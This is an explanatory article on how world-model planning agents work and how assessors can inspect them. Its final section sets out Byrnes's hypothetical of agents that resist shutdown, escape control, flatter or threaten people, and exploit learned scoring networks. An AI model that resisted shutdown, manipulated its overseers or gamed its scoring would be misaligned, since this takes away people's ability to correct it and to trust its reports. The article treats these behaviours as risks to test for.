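# Evaluating and overseeing autonomous AI agents that plan with learned world models

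## How an agent plans with a learned world model

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of past actions and their results, rather than writing the rules by hand, and the network then makes predictions for new cases. An agent that plans with a world model generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, scores the predicted results and carries out the sequence with the best score. A simpler design skips prediction and uses a policy, usually also a neural network, that maps what the agent observes directly to an action.

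The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some systems called world models generate video without taking any action as input, which limits their use for planning. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a network trained on video alone averages over whatever the people in the video happened to do, which gives a planner little basis for comparing actions.

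The agent's predictions are a new possible source of failure for safety evaluators to consider. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. They add that accurate prediction does not by itself establish safe behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the agent's decision process.

### The robot arm and the full glass

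Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table. It must carry plates to a tray on the far side, and a full glass of water stands on the direct route.

A camera above the table takes a picture several times a second. Each picture, together with the readings from the arm's joints, is an observation. Most of the numbers in a picture describe wood grain and lighting, so an encoder (a neural network, often pretrained on a large collection of images) compresses recent observations into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, written z. Zhu stresses that z need not correspond one to one with the true state of the table, since the encoder works only from what the sensors picked up. If a full glass and an empty one look the same from above, they may get nearly the same z, and every later step will treat them alike.

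The world model f takes z and an action a and predicts the next z. For the arm, an action might be "move the gripper 5 cm to the right". Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, recommend actions of about this size because a large learned model is too slow to call more than about 20 times a second. The model outputs gripper movements, and a faster conventional controller works out the forces in each joint.

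Feeding the predicted z back into f with a second action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and so on. Such a chain is a rollout, and the number of steps the agent looks ahead when it compares plans is the horizon, H. A cost function turns each rollout into one number that says how bad the predicted future is. The planner is the search procedure that proposes action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest cost. In symbols:

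$$z_1 = \text{encoder}(\text{observations})$$

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \quad t = 1, \dots, H$$

$$\text{chosen plan} = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \; \text{cost}(z_2, \dots, z_{H+1})$$

A common cost function needs only a picture of the goal. The designer encodes a photograph of the cleared table as a list of numbers, and the cost is the squared distance between that list and the last z in the rollout. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its standard form. Designers can add penalties, such as a large one for a tipped glass. Without that penalty, a tipped glass raises the cost only to the extent that the spilled water moves the final z away from the photograph's encoding.

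Agrawal and colleagues also describe how engineers usually train f. They take recorded triples of an observation, an action and the next observation, encode both observations, and adjust f until its prediction is close to the second encoding. Each training example covers a single step from a real starting point, but the planner uses f to predict many steps in a row, under actions that nobody has taken yet.

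### Searching with the cross-entropy method

An agent cannot try every plan. Ten possible moves per step and a horizon of ten steps give ten billion plans, and real actions are continuous. Many of these agents therefore use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Reuven Rubinstein devised to estimate the probability of rare events. CEM keeps a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for each action in the plan. It samples a batch of plans from these curves, runs each through f, and selects the few with the lowest cost. It then resets the means and spreads to match the selected plans and samples again.

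One small round shows the mechanism. The arm holds a plate and will reach the tray in two forward steps of fixed length, with the glass at the halfway point. The planner only chooses how far to shift sideways in each step, with plus for right and minus for left. Both bell curves start at a mean of 0 cm and a spread of 15 cm. The cost is the number of centimetres by which the plate misses the tray, plus 50 if f predicts a collision with the glass, which here happens whenever the arm passes within 10 cm of it. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

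| Plan | First shift | Second shift | Predicted result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | hits the glass, ends 2 cm off the tray | 52 |
| B | +18 | −6 | clears the glass, ends 12 cm off | 12 |
| C | −9 | +14 | hits the glass, ends 5 cm off | 55 |
| D | +14 | −16 | clears the glass, ends 2 cm off | 2 |
| E | −21 | −5 | clears the glass, ends 26 cm off | 26 |
| F | +7 | +20 | hits the glass, ends 27 cm off | 77 |

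The planner keeps D and B. Their first shifts, 14 and 18, average 16 with a spread of 2. Their second shifts, −16 and −6, average −11 with a spread of 5. The next six plans will therefore cluster around a detour to the right that passes the glass at 16 cm and ends 5 cm off the tray, and the sampler could now easily draw a nearly perfect plan such as +15, −15. The detour came from the penalty and the predictions rather than from an instruction to go around the glass, so its quality depends on both.

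Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. If plan E in the same table had been −15, +12, a good detour on the left with a cost of 3, the planner would have kept D and E. Their average has a first shift of −0.5, which leads straight into the glass. The spread would have stayed wide, at about 14 cm, so further rounds would normally settle on one side. It still matters which plan the agent carries out, because the final mean may be a plan that f has never scored. The robot planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) executes the start of the final mean, while *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) takes the first action of the best sequence.

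Real searches are larger. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard planner on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The planner samples 300 plans of 50 numbers each, keeps 30, and repeats this 30 times, which makes 9,000 rollouts before the agent moves. *In The Wild* samples 300 plans, keeps 10 and stops after 15 iterations. On a navigation dataset, the same work uses only 120 candidates and a single iteration, looking two seconds ahead. The search budget is a design choice, and a test result obtained with one budget may not hold for another.

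Other planning methods can replace CEM in the same loop. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes model-predictive path-integral control, which perturbs the current plan at random and moves it towards the lower-cost perturbations, with weights that depend on cost. Gradient-based planners skip most of the sampling. Because f is a neural network, they can compute which direction to change each action to reduce the predicted cost. Agrawal and colleagues matched or beat CEM with gradient planning in a tenth of the time on their tasks, but only after retraining the world model for gradient planning.

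### Replanning

Predictions drift from reality as a rollout gets longer, so few agents execute a long plan without looking again. Most find the best sequence of H actions, execute only the first K, take a new picture, encode it and search again. This is called model-predictive control. At one extreme, K is 1, as with the robot in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, which replans at every control step. It starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one block of actions, instead of from zero, so three CEM iterations are enough. At the other extreme, K equals H, and the agent executes the whole plan before it takes another picture.

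Replanning helps more on some tasks than on others. Yin and colleagues had agents carry out each plan in full, for up to three rounds of planning, and counted the failures after each round. On two simulated navigation tasks, 179 of 600 attempts had failed after the first round and 33 after the third. On Push-T, failures for one of the models they tested fell from 23 to 19 out of 150 attempts.

The glass example suggests that replanning has limits. If the plate lands 3 cm from the tray, the agent can see the error in the next picture and correct it in the next plan, but no plan can undo a spill. A new picture also corrects z but doesn't change f, so if f wrongly predicts that the gripper will clear the glass, the new search carries over that mistake. The new search does start closer to the glass and needs fewer predictions to reach it. Sometimes that will be enough to catch the mistake, and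 sometimes it will come too late for the gripper to stop.

### Three uses of the same model

So far the arm has used f to search when it makes a decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from two other uses, training a policy on imagined experience and judging another agent's behaviour. An assessor needs to know which use applies, because each leaves different things to inspect.

To train a policy, engineers use f as a simulator. The policy picks an action, f returns the next z, a reward predictor scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy, without risk to a real plate. The finished arm can then run on the policy alone. It reacts faster because, as Fung and colleagues note, planning takes more computation than calling a policy, although they expect planning to cope better with situations outside the training data. But the running system may produce no candidate plans or predicted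 costs for an assessor to read. The model's errors can also persist in the policy after the engineers have removed the model. For example, a policy trained in a model where glasses never spill may still handle them carelessly.

A world model can be used to judge another agent, in which case it issues no actions. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts one so that it starts from a proposed layout of the environment, imitates the trained agent's choices and predicts whether the episode will end in failure. For the arm, this would mean using the model to check many positions of the glass, then trying the suspicious ones on a real table. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such evidence depends on whether the simulated cases cover the conditions in which the agent will work and whether the judging model is sufficiently independent of the agent. If the same f both chose the plan and graded it, an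 error in how it models glasses would affect both the choice and the grade.

### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

Before computers could run such a model, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He compared this model to Kelvin's tide predictor and to the tank model that helped engineers design the Queen Mary. Around 1990, Richard Sutton applied the idea in a learning program called Dyna. As Sutton reports in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Dyna learned a model of a small maze while moving through it, and with 100 simulated steps for every real one it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed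 pairing a controller with a learned model in 1990, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits him and David Ha with first making the approach work at scale on images. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving in a racing game, trained an encoder to reduce each frame to 32 numbers, and trained a second network to predict those numbers for the next frame. A controller with only 867 adjustable parameters, which received the frame code and the predictor's internal state, averaged 906 points in the real game, where 900 counts as solving it. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions, and it then worked in the game itself.

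### Beyond the training data

Craik cautioned that a working model differs from the thing it imitates, so it is "bound somewhere to break down". A neural network is most likely to break down outside its training distribution, the range of situations and actions that its data covered.

If the arm's recordings come from human operators who moved slowly and kept well away from glasses, the data will contain thousands of careful detours and almost no collisions. Collecting more recordings of the same kind does little to fill that gap. The Shanghai team observes that rare faults and safety-critical failures, the events that matter most, may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

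The planner still tries actions unlike those in the training data. It draws its first candidates from a bell curve, regardless of what the operators did, and half of those in the table above hit the glass. Even harmless candidates can differ from what f was trained on. People and well-behaved controllers move smoothly, so consecutive actions in the Push-T training data have a correlation of 0.87, as Yin and colleagues found, whereas the standard CEM planner draws every action independently and produces jittery paths. For each of these candidates, f still returns a z in the usual format, and an ordinary f attaches no warning.

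Chaining predictions makes this worse. Each predicted z is the input for the next prediction, so a small early error can carry the rollout into latent states that Agrawal and colleagues describe as rarely or never present in training, where the errors are larger. The planner also selects plans on cost alone. If f mistakenly predicts that a fast swing will miss the glass, that swing gets a low cost and is kept, while a plan that f wrongly predicts will go badly is discarded. The search therefore tends to select plans that f wrongly predicts will go well, a problem called model exploitation.

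How often a planner leaves the range of the training data depends on its design as well as on the data. Yin and colleagues compared two planners on Push-T, both of which held each chosen action for five steps. With CEM, 0.7% of the resulting five-step movements fell outside that range. With a planner that executes a single sampled plan, 35.4% did. Holding actions lowered the second planner's success rate on Push-T but raised it on the two navigation tasks.

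## Identifying the model, the planner and the goal in different designs

The robot arm in the example has a separate encoder, world model, cost function and planner, so an assessor could test each one. Many real agents merge these parts or drop some of them before deployment, so an assessor first needs to find out what the agent takes in, what it predicts, where its goal enters, and what an outsider can inspect or change. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from table-top robot arms, simulated tasks and one video game.

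### LeCun's six modules

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for agents that plan with a world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines its six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes sequences of actions. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead and fills in what the sensors missed. A cost module turns the predictions into a single number, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

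The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers immediate harms, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. An outsider could read the hard-wired part, which is one basis for LeCun's claim that such agents would be safe. The critic is harder to read because it is learned. The configurator can also set up the cost differently for each task. Meta AI listed how to train the critic and how to build the configurator as open problems.

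The proposal also set out the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network learns to predict the encoding of what comes next instead of the picture itself. Meta AI gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the movement of every leaf on the roadside trees. A JEPA encoder may drop details that are hard to predict. This is useful for leaves, but the encoder may also drop a toddler near the table, who is hard to predict too. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every picture the same encoding, so its predictions are always correct but useless. Designers prevent this by adding a term to the training objective or by using an encoder that someone else has trained.

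The JEPA-style planners built so far implement only part of the proposal. They have an encoder, a world model and a search procedure, and their cost function is usually the distance to an image of the goal. They have no hard-wired intrinsic cost and no configurator, so arguments that depend on those modules do not apply to them.

### Planners that search in latent space

V-JEPA 2-AC comes closest to the arm in the example. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a frozen video encoder and a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The inputs are one camera image and the gripper's position. An action is seven numbers that change the gripper's position, angle and opening. The goal is a photograph. The agent plans with CEM and replans after every action.

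The researchers tested it in two labs that do not appear in the recordings, with ten attempts per task in each. The arm reached a given point every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% (65% for a box). Oddly, the longer task went better than the grasp it includes. Chance could explain some of this, with only twenty attempts per task, but people also gave the agent more help on the longer task. They supplied three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the agent switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The planner looked only one step ahead in the tests that timed it, so most of the long-range plan was in the photographs.

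Planning took 16 seconds per action. The researchers capped each movement at about 13 cm, because larger ones were unlike the training data, and tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. An assessor should record such settings as part of the system, since a success rate may not hold if the camera is moved.

The choice of encoder can greatly affect how often the agent reaches its goal. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor on top of a frozen image encoder that describes each patch of the picture separately. On the four simulated tasks scored by success rate, the agent reached its goal picture in 90% to 98% of trials. When they replaced the patches with a single summary of the whole picture from the same kind of encoder, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. With block shapes that were missing from the training data, the success rate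 was only 34% for the patch version.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses much further, reducing each picture to 192 numbers. The researchers train the encoder and predictor together on a single graphics card in a few hours. Their agent plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and beats it on Push-T. When they converted predicted states back into pictures, the pictures showed the overall scene but did not fully preserve details such as the gripper's angle, which determines whether an arm holding a full glass spills the water.

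Planning times mean little without the test conditions. Maes and colleagues report a complete plan in under a second. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, timed the same model at about 33.7 seconds under their own protocol and cut this to 16.1 seconds with their version, which predicts the state after a whole sequence of actions without predicting the states in between. This saves time and avoids some accumulated error, but the planner can then score a plan that spills the water halfway without predicting the moment of the spill.

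### Planning at several timescales

A planner that only tries to get closer to the goal picture has trouble with tasks that require moving away from it first. To move a cup, a robot arm has to go to the cup before the destination. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses this with HWM, a system that uses two world models. The slower one predicts over longer stretches and plans with "macro-actions", each of which compresses a run of ordinary actions into a few numbers. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the faster one, which plans the actual movements. Both levels replan as new pictures arrive.

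The table below compares HWM with single-level planners. The first three rows are results from a real robot arm, which received one goal image and no intermediate images.

| Task | Single level | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
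| Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The single-level planner in the first row is V-JEPA 2-AC, which had moved cups in 80% of attempts when given three photographs and in none when given one. An assessor who saw only the 80% could easily credit the agent with planning that people had done for it. HWM also needed up to three times less computation for planning. Such results were also possible without a world model. π0.5-DROID, a policy that follows written instructions, succeeded in 68% of attempts with the cup and 36% with the box, although it had learned from far more data.

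In HWM both levels share one kind of latent state, whereas *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% with less computation. Part of the gain came from changing where the distance to the goal was measured. A two-level model that measured it in the second level's encoding but still planned at the first level reached 31%.

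The higher levels in H-JEPA keep only what they can predict over long periods. On AntMaze, they retained the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs. In another simulation, they gradually lost track of a second object that moved on its own and sometimes jumped to a random place. They did not discard detail this way on the two simulated tasks that involve moving objects, where fast and slow movements are less distinct. Still, if the top level of a real robot omitted a person's hand from its latent state, it could set a subgoal that leads straight through the hand. The lower level might still represent the hand, but its objective would only reward reaching the subgoal.

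The random numbers used in the search also affect the results. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, ran H-JEPA three times on the same 50 maze tasks with the same world model. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and the outcome of almost half the tasks varied between runs. Longer searches kept lowering the predicted error after the real error had stopped falling. Their system replaces most of the search with a trained network that proposes plans, and uses the world model mainly to choose among them. It reached more goals with less computation. An assessor also has to examine this network, because the system is unlikely to choose a plan that the network never proposes.

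Without retraining the world model, an assessor of this kind of planner can log every candidate plan with its predicted cost, swap the goal picture, add a penalty or change the search budget. The latent states are lists of numbers, but Zhou and colleagues trained an optional decoder that turns them into pictures. The planner doesn't use those pictures, so a clear picture does not show that the cost function responds to what is in it.

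### Dreamer and policies trained in imagination

The Dreamer agents learn a world model, train a policy on its predictions and then act using the policy alone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third version, which learned by playing and was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a hand-built curriculum. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game during training.

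Its training has three phases. First, the network learns to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and from mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as crafting a particular tool. The researchers derived these rewards from a log of game events. In the last phase, the policy trains inside the world model, and a value predictor estimates the rewards beyond the end of each rollout. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the value predictor's estimate, and penalises the policy for moving too far from the imitated behaviour.

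Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. During play it received a fixed sequence of task labels that led towards the diamond, so people had again supplied the order of the steps. The designers set the goal through the training rewards and these labels. An operator can change the labels at run time, but a new kind of goal requires new rewards and more training.

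An outsider can inspect the world model well before deployment. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it in real time, who could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best rival model. Items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason, and the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play. The researchers trained the frame predictions on a representative sample of play, because clips chosen for their success would have made the model too optimistic. An assessor could look for this bias in other world models.

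During play there is much less to see. Dreamer 4's policy reads its features from the same network that predicts frames, so the network still runs, but the agent does not generate and compare futures before it acts. An assessor gets the observations, the task label and the action. (Some policies may contain a predictive model that nobody deliberately built, but finding it takes other methods.)

### MuZero and TD-MPC2: models that predict value

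DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a world model. The model's latent state has to support only three predictions: the next reward, the value of the position (the total reward expected from there on) and the move that a good search would choose. The model never predicts a board or a screen. A tree search uses the three predictions to compare lines of play.

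TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to robots and other continuous control tasks. It searches over short action sequences and adds a learned estimate of everything that comes later. Leaving aside some details, the score of a plan is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(z_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^{H}\, V(z_{H+1})$$

where r is the predicted reward, V is the predicted value of the last state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.99, the agent looks three steps ahead and it earns one point per step indefinitely. The total is 100 points, and the three predicted steps contribute 2.97 of them. The other 97% comes from V, which gives no account of the events it expects. An assessor who reads only the predicted steps would miss most of the reason for the choice.

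The goal also shapes what such a model represents. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If the arm earns points only for plates on the tray, nothing in training pushes its latent state to record whether the glass is full. If a penalty for spills is added after training, the model might then lack the information needed to apply it. Zhou and colleagues showed how much TD-MPC2 relies on its reward by training it without one and giving it goal pictures. It failed every trial on the four tasks scored by success rate. The test was outside TD-MPC2's intended use and was run by the developers of a competing design, so it is weak evidence of how well TD-MPC2 normally works.

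### Video models that control robots

Some researchers choose a robot's actions using a video model, which predicts pictures that anyone can watch. In one version, the planner proposes actions, the video model predicts the result of each, and the planner compares that result with a goal picture. The V-JEPA 2-AC team tried this with NVIDIA's video model, Cosmos, after training it further on the same kind of robot data as their own model. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, so a pick-and-place attempt would have taken over an hour. The robot reached a given point in 80% of trials and grasped a box in 20%, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. The team described this as the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and better-tuned versions may do better.

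In another version, the goal is a written instruction and the model generates a video of the task being done. The video serves as the plan, and other software works out the movements that would reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues tested one such system, AVDC, and found that individual frames looked realistic but objects could change implausibly between frames.

Watching the video is therefore a weak check, because a person can see that the glass stays upright but not whether the model got the glass's weight or the grip right. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers that build world models, most of them generative, and found only six with an interface for querying object states or physical parameters while the model runs. With the rest, an assessor who wants the distance between gripper and glass has to measure it from the pictures. The same limitation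 applies when video models serve as test environments for other agents.

### Language models that predict the effect of an action

An agent that works in a web browser or a command line can use a language model as its world model. WebDreamer, a research system from 2024, lists several possible actions, then asks a language model to describe what the website would look like after each one and to score how far that result would advance the user's request. It then carries out the action with the best score and looks at the real page. Predicting results before acting is useful on websites because some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

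This design is the easiest to inspect because the goal is an ordinary written instruction and the predictions are also readable. An outsider can edit the instruction, forbid certain actions or withhold a password. However, a written prediction can omit important consequences. For example, "The page will show a confirmation" may be correct but leave out that the shop will charge the user's card. The prediction may also have little influence on which action the agent chooses. An assessor can check this by altering a prediction and seeing whether the action changes.

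In many of these systems, one language model proposes the actions, predicts their effects and scores the results. If the model is wrong about what a button does, the same error can affect all three steps.

Many language-model agents skip the separate prediction step. They read the page, perhaps write some reasoning, and act. They may still anticipate consequences in that reasoning or inside the network, but they don't produce a list of alternative actions with predicted results. The assessor has to check the code or the logs to find out which kind of agent it is.

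### Where the designs stand in late 2026

The strongest general-purpose agents in late 2026 are language models. They write software, use computers and carry out long tasks that no published JEPA planner comes close to doing. Planners that search in latent space have had their best results on tasks with cups, boxes, drawers and simulated mazes. Evidence about those planners is most useful for judging similar robots and supports conclusions about general-purpose agents only indirectly.

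LeCun has since left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to develop world models. H-JEPA has authors from the company, and its code is public. Its success rates all come from simulation. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned movements with recorded human ones, and they name running the plans on an arm as a next step. The paper therefore gives an assessor no evidence about how an H-JEPA robot behaves around people or breakable objects.

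Other companies vary in how much they disclose. Meta's researchers have published real-robot success rates for V-JEPA 2-AC and HWM, though the main results do not distinguish a harmless miss from a dropped cup or a collision. NVIDIA released the weights of Cosmos, which allowed an outside team to test it on a robot. Google DeepMind described Dreamer 4's design and training in detail, but Wang, Deng and colleagues note that it presented its interactive video models Genie 2 and Genie 3 without a formal paper. Decart's Minecraft world model, Oasis, has a small version that anyone can download and a larger one, of undisclosed size, that people can play online. When a model can't be downloaded, outsiders can test its behaviour only through whatever interface the company offers and must rely on the company's account for the rest.

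An agent can combine several designs, so an assessor may need more than one row of this table. Dreamer 4, for example, is both a video model and a method for training a policy.

| Design | What goes in and what it predicts | Where the goal enters | What an outsider can inspect or change | Safety-relevant information it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space planners (V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel, HWM, H-JEPA) | Pictures and candidate actions; the next latent state | A goal picture, at run time | Candidate plans, predicted costs, the cost function and the search budget | Fine detail such as the gripper's angle; fast or erratic movement at higher levels |
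| Dreamer policies | Video and actions; future frames and rewards, during training | Rewards in training, a task label at run time | Imagined episodes before deployment; afterwards only observations, labels and actions | Events outside the model's short memory; the predicted results of the action it takes |
| MuZero and TD-MPC2 | Observations and candidate actions; rewards and values | Rewards, in training | The search and its scores, but no picture of the expected events | Anything that does not affect the reward, such as whether a glass is full |
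| Video models for robot control | Pictures with actions or an instruction; future video | A goal picture or a written instruction | The predicted video | Weight, force and grip, when the picture looks right without them |
| Language-model agents with a prediction step | A web page or command line and candidate actions; a description of the result | A written instruction | Written predictions, instructions and permissions | Side effects that the description leaves out, such as a card payment |

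## Arguments about what these agents could do

An assessor who has identified an agent's parts still has to decide which harms to look for. Everyone agrees that a robot arm can break a glass, but people disagree about whether a planning agent could come to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or tamper with its own scoring, and whether a well-written cost function would prevent this. Most of the arguments concern agents far more capable than the planners described so far. This section therefore applies each argument both to the arm with the full glass and to an imagined agent that plans with a world model well enough to do scientific research or run a company.

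### LeCun's case for safety by design

LeCun is optimistic about the safety of such agents because of how they choose their actions. His lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) split the agent's cost function into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task objective applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrail objectives apply to every state on the way there. A planner with several levels would have guardrails at each level. LeCun says the resulting systems would be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and he repeats the line in later slides (LeCun, 2025). In April 2026, he still described a search for actions "subject to safety guardrails" (LeCun, 2026).

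The argument runs as follows:

- The agent acts only by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost.
- People write the cost, and the agent cannot alter it.
- Fixed guardrail terms give a high cost to any plan that would cause harm.
- Therefore the agent will not choose a harmful plan while it can find a harmless one.

In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun put the argument briefly: "the only actions they can take are towards completing objectives we give them". He considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. There would also be many simpler, lower-level ones, such as a rule against running people over.

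Part of the case for these agents rests on a comparison with language models, which the 2024 slides call uncontrollable. If each token a language model writes has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 tokens and an error rate of 1%. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and language models that prove theorems and write long programs evidently do. Errors can also compound in this way over a long rollout of a world model. Both a planner and a language-model agent can correct themselves by making new observations, so the comparison doesn't favour either design by much.

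How much protection a guardrail gives depends on how it enters the sum. The simplest version is a penalty:

$$\text{cost} = \text{task}(z_{H+1}) + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{H+1} g(z_t)$$

Here g is 1 if a predicted state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, λ was 50 and the task cost was the distance from the tray in centimetres. Suppose clutter on the table forces every detour to end 60 cm from the tray. A detour then has a total cost of 60, while going straight through the glass has a total cost of 50, so the planner breaks the glass.

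Uncertainty creates a similar trade-off. If f predicts a 10% chance that a plan will hit the glass and the planner averages over outcomes, the expected penalty is 5, so the planner will choose that plan if it lands 6 cm closer. The slides also allow for planning against the worst case, which would rule the plan out. Designers can instead make the guardrail a strict constraint, so that the planner discards every plan that breaks it. They then have to decide what the arm does when no plan is left. Stopping is usually safe for an arm over a table, but not for one holding a pan of hot oil over somebody's hand.

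Even a strict constraint applies only to predicted states. If the latent state omits the water level, or f wrongly predicts a clear path, the harmful plan still satisfies the constraint. The conclusion should therefore be weaker than LeCun's. It should be only that the agent will not choose a plan that it predicts to be harmful, as the constraint defines harm.

This is still worth having for the arm, because engineers can define a minimum distance to the glass, measure it with a separate sensor and test the rule thousands of times. It is harder for the agent that runs a company, because nobody has a formula for submission to humans. Its designers would have to specify which humans, what happens when they disagree, and whether an order counts if the person giving it had read a misleading report from the agent. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on a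 discussion in Seoul that October, LeCun expects goal-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act. He conceded that building this is not simple but called it a problem that engineering can solve.

### Byrnes's critique of the fixed cost

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone yet knows what to write in the fixed part, the intrinsic cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) reviews the passages of LeCun's 2022 proposal that describe this cost. In them, LeCun suggests terms for pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity, and social terms such as pleasure in human company and praise, or discomfort at human pain. The configurator can adjust even this supposedly immutable module for each task, so an assessor would want to know which safety terms the configurator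 can turn down.

Byrnes's argument has these steps:

- An agent with almost any long-term goal can pursue it better if it stays switched on, keeps the goal and gains resources. (Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence.)
- Hunger, pain and curiosity are goals of this kind, and people may stand in the way of satisfying them.
- Nobody knows how to write a cost that makes such an agent care about people for their own sake.
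- Therefore an agent that followed the proposal would have reasons to escape control and no dependable reason not to.

An agent that expects people to refuse to recharge its battery could charm them into doing so, or arrange a power supply that needs no permission. Byrnes thinks removing the hunger term would not help much, because an agent with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also has reasons to avoid shutdown. Curiosity may be hard to remove too, since the agent might not learn without it. Another objection is that humans feel hunger and curiosity and can still be good colleagues. Byrnes answers that most humans also have innate drives towards friendship and kindness, and that people without these drives do not become kind just because others treat them well.

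The 2022 proposal describes the social terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would be implemented. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and add it to the fixed cost. Byrnes then imagines people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the machine for keeping the drug flowing. The network might give this scene nearly perfect scores for company, joy and praise.

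This lurid example illustrates an ordinary technical problem. The frozen network learned from a limited set of frames, but the planner searches for futures that the network scores well, including futures unlike any of those frames. The critic has the same weakness. The search can therefore find a scene that the fixed cost misjudges or a plan whose long-term cost the critic underestimates. Both errors resemble model exploitation, except that the error is in the scoring rather than the world model.

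The scoring part of this argument applies to the arm, but the power-seeking part does not. The arm plans only a few seconds ahead and can only move a gripper, so no plan in its search involves persuading anybody, whatever its cost function contains. The scoring problem could arise if a network estimates from the latent state whether the glass is upright. A movement that knocks the glass over behind the plate, out of the camera's view, may get a perfect score, so the assessor should look for damage that the score cannot detect.

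Both parts apply to the company agent. It needs money to operate, and its owners, lenders and regulators can all cut off the supply. Its actions are messages, payments and contracts, which work by influencing people. If its cost falls when the owner approves of its work, the agent can lower the cost through honest good work, but also through flattering reports and threats. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026) recommends putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed objective and seeing what comes to mind. An assessor can do this for each term in a cost function before running any test.

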